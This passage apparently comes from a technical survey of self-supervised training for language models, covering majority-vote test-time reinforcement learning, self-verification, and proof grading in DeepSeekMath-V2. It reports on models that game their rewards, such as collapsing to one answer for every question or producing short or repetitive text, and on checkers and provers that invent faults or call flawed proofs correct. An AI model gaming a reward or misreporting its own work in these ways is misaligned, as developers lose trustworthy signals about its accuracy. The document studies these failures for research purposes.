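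After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This strategy is ideal for earning the reward, because if a model answers "7" to everything, its responses always agree and each earns a reward of 1. The training reward jumped as accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

He and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. At first, training on votes matched or beat training on true answers in three contests. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty strength and number of responses per question, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes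 through the training set.

When a model collapses also depends on the model. In one comparison, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version already trained on example responses improved before it collapsed. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse when trained on their own majority votes also tended to gain more from training on true answers.

### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

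A developer can also reward the model for being confident in its response, which takes only one sample and does not require answers that a program can compare. He and colleagues tested four such rewards alongside voting:

| Reward | What earns a high reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The same final answer as most other responses | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Predictions for the next token that are far from uniform | Slow decline |
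| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 35% and a 100-token response 0.003%, so the reward favours short responses. Averaging over the tokens removes this bias but creates another, since a model can raise its average by repeating a phrase it can easily predict.

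### How training on wrong answers can fix other problems

He and colleagues also trained a model on one problem at a time, to see whether it corrected its mistakes or only became more confident in them. They chose 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and used a confidence-based reward (trajectory-level entropy). Training changed the model's preferred answer from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model mostly grew more confident in the answer it already preferred.

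The results were different for problems outside the training set. He and his colleagues took six problems on which the response with the highest reward was usually wrong, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Every copy learned to solve two unseen problems that the original model had got wrong. These were the same two that had improved in the first experiment, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

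A larger test supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong. After 100 steps, none of its pseudo-labels were right, but its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had gone up.

Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation. Each training step adds up the changes computed from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to the shared parameters. In batches of 64 or 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's responses to it. One wrong label therefore does little harm by itself, and the total harm depends on whether the errors from many questions push the parameters in the same direction.

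If they do not, they largely cancel. Suppose a batch has B questions, and a fraction ε of them have wrong labels. Let R be the size of the part of the update that points in a wrong direction, relative to the size of the update that true answers would give. Then

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

Here s_e is the typical size of a single question's error, and s_g is the typical size of its true-answer contribution. The two ρ terms measure alignment across questions, one for the errors and one for the true-answer contributions. A ρ of 0 means there is no shared direction, and a ρ of 1 means they all point the same way.

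Wilson and colleagues measured ρ_g at about 0.022 for questions whose majority answer was right. With that value, if half the labels are wrong and the errors are as large as the true contributions, R depends on how much the errors share a direction. If they share none, R is 0.28 for a batch of 256 questions and 0.07 for 4,096. If they are as aligned as the true contributions, R is 0.54 for 256 questions and at least 0.5 for any batch size.

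The measured errors had almost no shared direction, with an alignment below 0.001, about the same as for a random reward. On five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average voting update pointed in the same direction as the average true-answer update, within the margin of error. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions studied. The voting update still raised the expected accuracy on 82% of those questions, mainly because of what the model learned from the other questions.

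To test whether alignment matters more than the number of errors, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the true right-or-wrong verdicts on a set of responses. Reversing 20% at random left the direction of the average update unchanged. When they reversed the same share by length, marking the longest right responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses right, the cosine with the true update fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. With 31% reversed by length, the update pointed slightly away from the true direction.

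The effect also appeared on 134 hard problems that were not used in training. The base model's majority vote was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on votes, the model's vote was right on 13 of those 66, about three times the rate Wilson and colleagues would expect from drawing new samples. It was wrong on three of the 68 problems that the base model's vote had gotten right.

### Two accounts of the same method

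These results seem to conflict with those of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The pseudo-labels were almost always wrong, but the model's responses still converged until close to 100% of them gave the majority answer, and accuracy ended at zero.

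The model's accuracy fell to zero, but it had got only 0.8% of its attempts right before training. The run is therefore better evidence that agreement can grow without accuracy improving than that training on the majority vote destroys a skill. The evidence of harm is stronger on a set of 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions, where TTRL cut the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

Failures this large were not typical. Wang and colleagues tried TTRL on 30 combinations of five models and six tests. It improved the final score in 23, lowered it in four and collapsed before the end in three. A method that rewards low entropy collapsed in 11 of the 30.

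The two papers study different things. Wilson and colleagues measured the direction of individual updates over large, varied batches. Their main comparison covers 20 steps, or about 5,000 questions, whereas the most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed only after nearly 70,000 questions. Even in the 20-step run, errors from successive steps built up slightly faster than they would have with no shared direction, which is a warning sign.

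After 20 steps, the majority vote of the model trained on true answers was right on 84.5% of MATH-500, compared with 77.2% for the model trained on votes and 74.7% for the base model. So two kinds of training can start in the same direction and still produce models with different accuracy. Wilson and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Base for all their training runs, and Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

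Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when one misconception affects many questions, or when the model sees the same questions so often that errors accumulate. The AIME 2025 run fits the second case, because the model went through the same 30 problems 240 times, in batches of 24.

But repetition is not always harmful. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, while those trained on 512 or more did. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model's responses to each question soon agree completely. They then all earn the same reward, so the model has nothing left to learn from them. On a large set, the model can keep earning rewards on new questions by becoming more consistent, and giving the same answer to everything may be easier than solving them. This explains the results of He and colleagues, but not why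 the model trained on AIME 2025 ended at zero.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to discard the majority answer when the vote is close. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a method that rewards the majority answer only if agreement is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. Shafayat and colleagues tried a simpler version, training only on the third of the DAPO problems where the base model's answers agreed most. The model did not collapse in three passes through this smaller set, and it did about as well as one trained on the full set with true answers.

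Abstaining removes many unreliable labels, but also many of the hard questions where a developer most needs labels. It also doesn't catch mistakes the model makes confidently. A rule that requires more than 50% of the votes would skip the 40/45/15 question at first. But if training on other questions made the model more consistent in general, the wrong answer could later pass the threshold.

Another remedy is to take more samples for each vote. Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a limited sample may fail to show which answer is most probable. More samples reduce only the second. They make the label more stable, but when the most probable answer is wrong, as with the 40/45/15 question, they also make the label more likely to be wrong.

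Wang and colleagues found that accuracy improved more steadily as they raised the number of samples from 16 to 64. But He and colleagues found that the collapse came sooner with 32 samples than with 8.

Wang and colleagues' own method makes smaller updates when the vote is close. It also stores responses to questions on which the model's answers were once unanimous, and trains on them again if the majority answer later changes. This protects an early consensus even if it was wrong. The method matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of the 30 combinations, but it still collapsed in two.

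A developer can also stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found when to stop by checking accuracy against the true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems. This takes few labels, but they have to come from outside the model.

They also took all the labels from the original model, so that the student could not change them by becoming more uniform. This made training much more stable, and the results were about as good as with updated labels. However, Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20 the original model's labels gave only 63% of the useful part of the true-answer update, compared with 98% for the current model's labels, even though the two sets were right on similar shares of questions (33% and 35%).

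Other researchers have tried to get more information from the same samples. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote reduces dozens of responses to one answer and discards the others, even when one of them is right. Yang and colleagues gave more weight to responses the model was confident in, and made smaller updates on questions where nearly all the answers agreed. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on AIME 2024 from 22.1% to 23.5%, but most of the gap to training on true answers remained.

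*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings in outside information by running code to weight the votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* uses only the model itself, which summarises, compares and chooses among responses, one for each candidate answer. This produces more accurate labels than voting. A rare correct answer can be chosen, but only if the model can recognise it despite usually getting the question wrong.

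## Can extra checking produce labels that improve the checker?

A model can read a finished answer and judge whether it is right, an ability that majority voting doesn't use. If the model judges answers better than it produces them, its judgments can pick out better labels than its votes. A developer can also use extra compute to check the same answer many times, then train the checker to reach that more careful verdict in a single check.

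### The generation-verification gap

The *generation-verification gap* is the improvement a model gets by using its own judgments to choose or reweight its own answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it a formula. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers, and let u(x, y) be the rating that a checker g gives to answer y for question x. A function w turns the rating into a weight, such as 1 for ratings above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Reweighting the answers gives a new distribution,

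f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(u(x, y)),

and the gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f).

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. When w = e^(u/b), the reweighting is the same as the full update in the last section, except that the checker's rating replaces the vote.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and, as a checker, accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It accepts half of all its answers (0.32 + 0.18), and 64% of those are right. The gap between the accuracy of the accepted answers and the model's original accuracy is therefore 24 points. The relative gap is 40%, which is 24 divided by the 60 points of possible improvement. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, both gaps would be zero however many answers it sampled. A student trained on the accepted answers gains at least the gap minus whatever it loses by copying them imperfectly.

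Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers per question. On two sets of math problems, small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had no gap with nearly every checking method, even though they solved some of the problems. When the models wrote out their reasoning before rating an answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. With a fixed checker, the gap shrank as the answering model got stronger, because its mistakes were harder to detect.

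A check that is easy for a program can still be hard for a model. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of 4×4 sudoku puzzles and gained another 17 points by checking its solutions, but the 7B version gained nothing from checking.

Repeating the process closed the gap within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. Coverage at large k also fell, perhaps because the models rejected correct answers that they rarely produced.

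### Recognising facts

Song and colleagues found that checking answers barely improved accuracy on factual questions, and suggested that this is because a model either knows a fact or does not. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of the questions correctly, and checking its answers added less than half a percentage point.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and more training on the same facts usually closed the gap. Later training on unrelated facts reopened the gap by damaging recall more than recognition.

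The same pattern appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, two leading model families at the time. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When given a score to check, it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it judged its own answers equally well, 87% of those it accepted would be right, 37 points higher than its accuracy without checking.

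The real gap is probably smaller, because the wrong scores came from the researchers rather than the model, and a model already finds its own mistakes plausible. This difference may also explain part of the disagreement with Song and colleagues, whose models judged their own answers.

More reasoning did not meaningfully improve either skill, so extra inference compute is a poor source of factual labels. Recognition can also be out of date. After Davidson and colleagues trained their models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one as well.

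### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade proofs

The most developed attempt to improve a checker with its own labels is DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write and grade mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A program that compares final answers can't reliably grade such proofs, because faulty reasoning can lead to a right answer and many proofs have no final answer.

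The researchers first collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of the proofs. A proof got 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. They then used reinforcement learning to train the checker to describe any faults in a proof and grade it. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's grade and s′ was the checker's.

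Under this reward, a checker that gives a flawed proof the right grade earns full reward even if it invented the fault. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the checker's analyses too, and trained a second model on those grades to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the checker's reward by the second model's score. The average quality of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were no less accurate. However, the second model both helped set the reward and produced these quality scores, so the improvement may partly reflect that model's biases.

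The loophole matters in other models too. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 888 expert-graded proofs. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected 71% of the invalid proofs but gave a sound reason for only 56%.

The checker then supplied the reward for training a model that writes proofs. This model also had to grade its own work, and its reward was 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. A proof graded 0 earns 0.24 if the model describes the flaws accurately and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate checker easily found faults.

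### Labels without graders

As the proofs got better, their faults became harder to find, and expert grading took longer. Shao and colleagues replaced it with an automatic procedure:

1. The checker analyses a proof n times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports faults, the model judges m times whether they are real. The analysis survives if most of these judgments confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest grade survive, the proof gets that grade.
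4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets full marks.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to experts.

Here the student is the checker making one analysis, and the labeller is the same checker making many analyses and then examining their findings. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figure. Human judgment still shaped the labels, because the checker had been trained on expert grades for both steps.

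### Why confirming a fault is easier than finding one

A checker has to examine every step of a proof to find a fault, without knowing which step is wrong, if any, but it can concentrate on one claim when confirming a fault that has already been reported.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared rating whole solutions with rating specific reported faults, using the open model gpt-oss-120b on research-level mathematics. When the model rated whole solutions, it ranked a flawed one as worse than a valid one about 68% of the time. When it rated reported faults, it told serious faults from the rest about 90% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of items, but a direct comparison of complete methods also favored checking specific faults. When at most 5% of valid solutions were rejected, searching for faults and then confirming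 them caught 58% of the flawed solutions, compared with 36% for voting on whole solutions.

Repeated analysis helps because one success is enough. If a single analysis finds a fault with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent analyses finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault that one analysis finds 20% of the time, this gives:

| Analyses | At least one finds the fault | More than half find it |
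|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 3% |
| 8 | 83% | 1% |
| 16 | 97% | 0.1% |
| 32 | 99.9% | under 0.01% |

A majority vote on the proof would therefore miss this fault almost every time, and more votes would make a miss more likely. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used graded solutions to olympiad problems to compare majority voting with rejecting a solution if any check found a fault. The second rule worked better as the number of checks rose, while majority voting hardly changed.

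But rejecting a proof after any reported fault also rejects many correct proofs. If each analysis has a 10% chance of reporting a fault in a correct proof, 16 analyses will produce at least one false report for 81% of correct proofs. The second check removes most of these false reports. If five judgments are made on each report and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. If a low grade requires fault reports from two analyses to pass this check, fewer than 1% of correct proofs get a low grade, while 83% of proofs with the fault from the table still do. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is optimistic for repeated runs of one model.

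Some models need the second check more than others. Huang and colleagues examined cases in which a model had rejected a solution that human graders had marked correct. Of 20 such rejections by the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were unfounded, compared with two of 20 by GPT-5. In the other 18 cases, GPT-5 had found errors that the graders had missed, which were serious in nine cases and minor in nine.

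### Faults that no analysis finds

If p is zero, 1 − (1 − p)^n is also zero, however large n is. A proof whose only fault is of this kind gets full marks, and the label trains the checker to accept the fault. The proof-writing model also gets the full reward despite the fault, so training does not discourage the mistake.

Suppose that for half of all faults, a single analysis has a 20% chance of finding the fault, and for the other half it has no chance. Sixteen independent analyses raise the overall detection rate from 10% to 49%, and no number of analyses can raise it above 50%. Of the faults still missed, 97% are ones the checker cannot detect. Training on the faults it can detect might help it recognise some of the others, but its own labels could not be used to measure that improvement.

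Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured this problem on school mathematics, where they knew the right answers but hid them from the checker. The checker, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. It therefore missed a larger share of the stronger model's mistakes, as Song and colleagues' results would suggest.

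Rajput and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's corrections to its rejected answers. Throughout the run, about 3% of the answers that reached users were wrong according to the checker, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single run, and the training made the model worse, but the gap is too large to be sampling noise. DeepSeek's checker had the advantage of improving alongside the model it graded, although its automatic labels could not measure what both missed.

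Varying how the checker searches can find more faults. Nie and colleagues divide a solution into smaller and smaller parts and check each one, keeping the full solution as context. With stronger models, their method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, and the papers' main conclusions held after revision.

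### What the competition results leave open

DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students in North America. The best human score that year was 90. The model also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's grading of its own work.

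The scores depend on a great deal of inference compute. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then revised the best proofs using the reported faults, for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. The scores therefore measure what the model can do with this full budget, and are weak evidence of how well it does in a single attempt.

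Shao and colleagues also do not show how much the automatic labels contributed to the final model's performance. They do not compare the final model with one that skipped the last two rounds, or with one that used expert grades in those rounds. The base model, the early expert grades, the second check and the large search could each account for much of the performance.

Kong and colleagues provide some evidence on the other components. They trained a 35-billion-parameter checker with a similar second check on its reasoning, and accepted a proof only if none of eight separate passes found a serious fault. The checker did substantially better than GPT-5.5 on proofs held out from training. But its training labels came mainly from about 2,000 expert annotations, so the result supports the second check and repeated passes more than it supports automatic labelling.

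Nie and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of automatic labels. They trained only the part of their system that confirms faults. For solutions known to be wrong, the same model saw a reference answer and judged each reported fault five times, and a fault counted as real if at least three judgments confirmed it. For solutions known to be right, every reported fault counted as false. With at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, the share of flawed solutions caught changed as follows:

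| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 70% | 90% |
| Research-level problems | 58% | 62% |
| Recent competition problems (Hard2Verify) | 85% | 83% |

On the last test, the original system already caught nearly every flawed solution in which the search had found a real fault, so better confirmation could add little. The experiment shows that a checker can learn from labels made with extra checking. But it also used reference answers and the known status of each solution, which DeepSeek's final rounds did not have.

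People can also audit automatic labels without grading every proof. *ProofVerifier* (2026) kept labels on which several models agreed and had people check samples from each part of the data. This took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 for full grading. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes its labels for individual proof steps from a formal proof checker.

### Learning to check from a reference solution

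A reference solution can make up for a checker's weakness during training, even if the checker has to work without one later. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) used the same model, Qwen3-8B, as teacher and student. Both received the problem and an attempted solution, but only the teacher received a reference solution. The student learned to match the teacher's comments and verdict, and also received a reward when its own verdict was right.

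This training makes labelling easier by giving the teacher a correct solution to compare with the attempt, while the student has to find the flaw without it. The teacher's advantage comes more from the information in that solution than from extra compute.

Wu and Raghunathan then placed the trained checker in a loop with a model that solves problems. The model wrote a solution, revised it after reading the checker's comments, and earned a reward if its final answer matched the known one. They started with a model already trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers until it stopped improving. The tests used about 150 problems that the original Qwen3-8B had never solved in 32 attempts, and about 150 that it had solved less than 20% of the time.

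| Training | Single attempt, never-solved problems | Single attempt, rarely solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 10.7% | 36.7% |
| Further training with the checker | 14.7% | 47.7% |

Continuing the ordinary training for the same number of steps gave no improvement. The trained model made its single attempts without a checker, so it had learned something from the comments that it could apply without them. Averaged over the two groups, its single-attempt accuracy was 31.2%, about the same as the 30.4% that the starting model reached with its full budget of 20 rounds of checking and revision.

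The model achieved about four fifths of this gain without the trained checker. When it criticised its own work during training, without reference solutions but with rewards still based on the known final answers, its average single-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. The trained checker mattered more after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy reached 43.3% with it and 39.4% with self-criticism.

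Wu and Raghunathan also tried a second check on the checker's comments, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, and found it had little effect. They used GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's specially trained model, so the small effect may be due more to the substitute than to the method.

### Combining weak checkers

Another way to spend more compute on checking is to use many different checkers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 open models that judge or score answers. Their accuracy varies widely, so Weaver gives more weight to the better ones. It estimates their accuracy mostly from how often they agree with each other, and needs true labels for only about 1% of the questions.

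In a simplified case, a developer can work out how accurate three checkers are from how often they agree, without knowing any right answers. Suppose the checkers make independent mistakes, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If two of them have accuracies a and b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Twice this probability minus one equals (2a − 1)(2b − 1). If the three pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, and each checker does better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%.

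Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Averaged over four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Unweighted average of ten highly ranked scoring models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9% |

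Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" to mean the difference between a method's accuracy and the figure in the last row. Weaver reduces this gap to 4.2 points, from 19.7 for majority voting. Song and colleagues use the term differently, so that a larger gap means more improvement.

A model of about 400 million parameters, trained on Weaver's combined scores, kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using less than a thousandth of the compute for checking. Extra checking therefore produced labels that made a small checker much better, but that checker did not outperform the system that labelled its data.

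Shared mistakes can make the weighting wrong. Suppose the second and third checkers in the simplified case are copies of the same model and are right 70% of the time, while the first is still right 90% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the first checker 66% of the time. The same calculation then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and the first checker's at 66%. Real checkers are rarely exact copies, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gains diminished as they added more checkers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

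## How close does self-made supervision come to training on true answers?

The most successful checkers in the last section had learned from expert grades or reference solutions. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model can gain from only its own judgments and questions without answers, and compares that with the gain from training on true answers.

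### Truth-tellers and liars

The main experiments used logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. The model has to work out who is which from what the people say about themselves and each other. A program generates the puzzles, so each has one known solution. A puzzle with two people has four possible answers, and one with eight people has 256.

Most of the training used puzzles with two or three people, while the tests had two to eight. Each training puzzle went through four steps:

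1. The model writes eight solutions.
2. It judges each solution 16 times.
3. A solution counts as right if at least 60% of the judgments accept it, and as wrong if at least 60% reject it. The rest are discarded.
4. Training pairs right solutions with wrong ones and makes the model favour the former.

For the comparison, a program replaced the model's judgments with the true answers. Qi and colleagues also tried a version with feedback, in which the model criticises a solution and revises it over several rounds. These are the scores of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters:

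| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own labels, one round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Own labels, with feedback | 75.8% | 46.4% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| Own labels, three rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Own labels, 2–3 people and then 4–5 | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| True answers, one round | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
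| True answers, 2–3 people and then 4–5 | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

The 53.3% from true answers took two stages of training, so it should be compared with the 44.8% that the model reached after the same two stages on its own labels. Training on its own labels produced 62% of the gain from training on true answers. The share was the same after one stage, when the model scored 40.7% with its own labels and 46.6% with true answers.

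The figures for repeated training are slightly optimistic, because each is the best result from several thresholds for accepting a solution, and a developer without true answers would not know which threshold to choose. Third-round results ranged from 40.4% to 44.1% depending on the threshold, while the best second-round result was 43.3%.

Self-made labels could replace true answers in the first stage of training without lowering the score, but not in the second. When the model trained on its own labels first and true answers second, it reached 53.3%, the same as with true answers in both stages. In the opposite order, it reached 48.0% at most.

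The model could still learn more from the same small puzzles after the first round. A second round of training on them brought it to 53.2% with true answers and 43.3% with its own labels.

### Size, budget and harder problems

The model learned this much from a very poor judge. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the 4B model accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so it judged only 55% of them correctly.

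Training on pairs makes better use of such verdicts than you would expect from this figure. A pair helps if it favours a right solution over a wrong one, and does harm if it does the reverse. If the rates in the sample hold for every puzzle, the ratio of helpful to harmful pairs is (26 × 29) / (24 × 21), or 1.5, for the 4B model and 1.1 for the 1B model. After one round of training, the ratios rose to 7.4 and 2.0 respectively, even though the training rewarded only solving puzzles. These ratios are rough because the samples are small.

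The next table compares one round of training on true answers with the best result from one round of training on self-made labels, with or without feedback. The last column gives the share of the gain from true answers that the model achieved with its own labels.

| Model | Before training | Own labels | True answers | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
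| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |

Tossing a coin for each person would score 7.1%, so the 1B model barely beat chance and had almost no skill to build on. The Qwen model is larger than Gemma 3 4B but started with a much lower score and gained much less from its own labels. Initial skill at the task may therefore matter more than size.

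The 12B model's result with feedback is within the normal variation of its result with true answers. However, one round of training on true answers on small puzzles added only 6 points, so a small gain was enough to match it. A second stage with true answers added nearly 7 points for the 4B model, but Qi and colleagues report no such stage for the 12B model.

Feedback also takes a lot of compute. Even the basic method requires 128 judgments per puzzle, and feedback adds a new critique and a new solution at every revision. Most successful corrections by the 4B model took three to five revisions. In a sample of 100 solutions, one revision corrected 27 of the 41 wrong ones but made 12 of the 59 right ones wrong. The 1B model made nearly as many right solutions wrong as it corrected. Without feedback, extra judgments were usually a better use of compute than extra solutions.

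On puzzles with six to eight people, training on its own labels doubled the 4B model's accuracy from 10.3% to 20.6%, while training on true answers raised it to 28.2%. Its coverage hardly changed. After three rounds, it solved 78.8% of all the test puzzles at least once in 32 attempts, up from 78.0% before training. Coverage is a crude measure here, since 32 random guesses would solve about 60% of the puzzles. But the pattern was the same on MATH-500, where guessing helps much less. Accuracy in one attempt rose from 75.8% to 78.3%, while coverage rose only from 93.8% to 94.0%. The model got better at solving problems in one attempt, but there was little sign that it could solve problems it couldn't solve before.

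The smaller gain in mathematics is somewhat surprising. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model cannot reliably judge solutions to open-ended problems, which made up part of the training set. But in a separate test, the 4B model judged 81% to 89% of MATH solutions correctly, depending on the instructions, compared with 53% to 60% of puzzle solutions. It probably also gained less because it already solved three quarters of the MATH-500 problems and had less room to improve.

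### Why progress slows down

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe diminishing gains with a pair of equations. Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about a single answer, measured by the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Let U_v be its uncertainty about the answer it selects from several, using its own ratings and probabilities. The gap between them is G = U_s − U_v. Training on the selected answers lowers both uncertainties, at rates that depend on the gap:

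dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is the number of passes through the training questions, and α, β, k and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. Sun and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, so the model gets better at solving faster than it gets better at selecting. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b).

The gap stops changing when kG = b, so its limit is G∞ = b/k. If G₀ is the initial gap, the solution is

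G(t) = G∞ + (G₀ − G∞)e^(−k(α − β)t).

The limit for solving follows from the ratio of the rates. At every moment, U_s falls α/(α − β) times as fast as the gap, so the same is true of the total decline:

U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − [α/(α − β)] × (G₀ − G∞).

Suppose U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.6, the gap between them narrows from 0.4 to 0.1, and α is three times β. Then U_s falls by 0.45 (1.5 × 0.3) to 0.55, and U_v falls to 0.45. The model ends up better at solving than it originally was at selecting, because its selection also improved. If β were zero, U_s could fall only to 0.7. A larger initial gap or a β closer to α allows more improvement.

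Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten passes of training, and the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in Phi-4-mini's uncertainty. The model's accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the fitted rate of decay was 0.244 per pass. At that rate, the remaining distance to the limit halves about every 2.8 passes, and ten passes cover 91% of the initial distance.

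A good fit to ten points on a smooth curve is fairly weak evidence for the mechanism, since many processes slow down this way. Uncertainty is also an imperfect substitute for accuracy. The two moved in opposite directions in most of the tests, but not for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, and a model trained on its own majority vote can become more certain while its accuracy collapses. The equations can't describe such a collapse because they only allow performance to improve or level off.

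### What a little outside data changes

Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. In their equations, this lowers U_v and so widens the gap again, giving the student more to learn. An approximate solution suggests that the final result depends on the total amount of outside data, not on when the developer introduces it.

They tested this by adding all the outside answers at the start, spreading them evenly, or adding them all in the eighth pass. Averaged over the three schedules, the results were:

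| Model and questions | Before training | Own answers only | With outside answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

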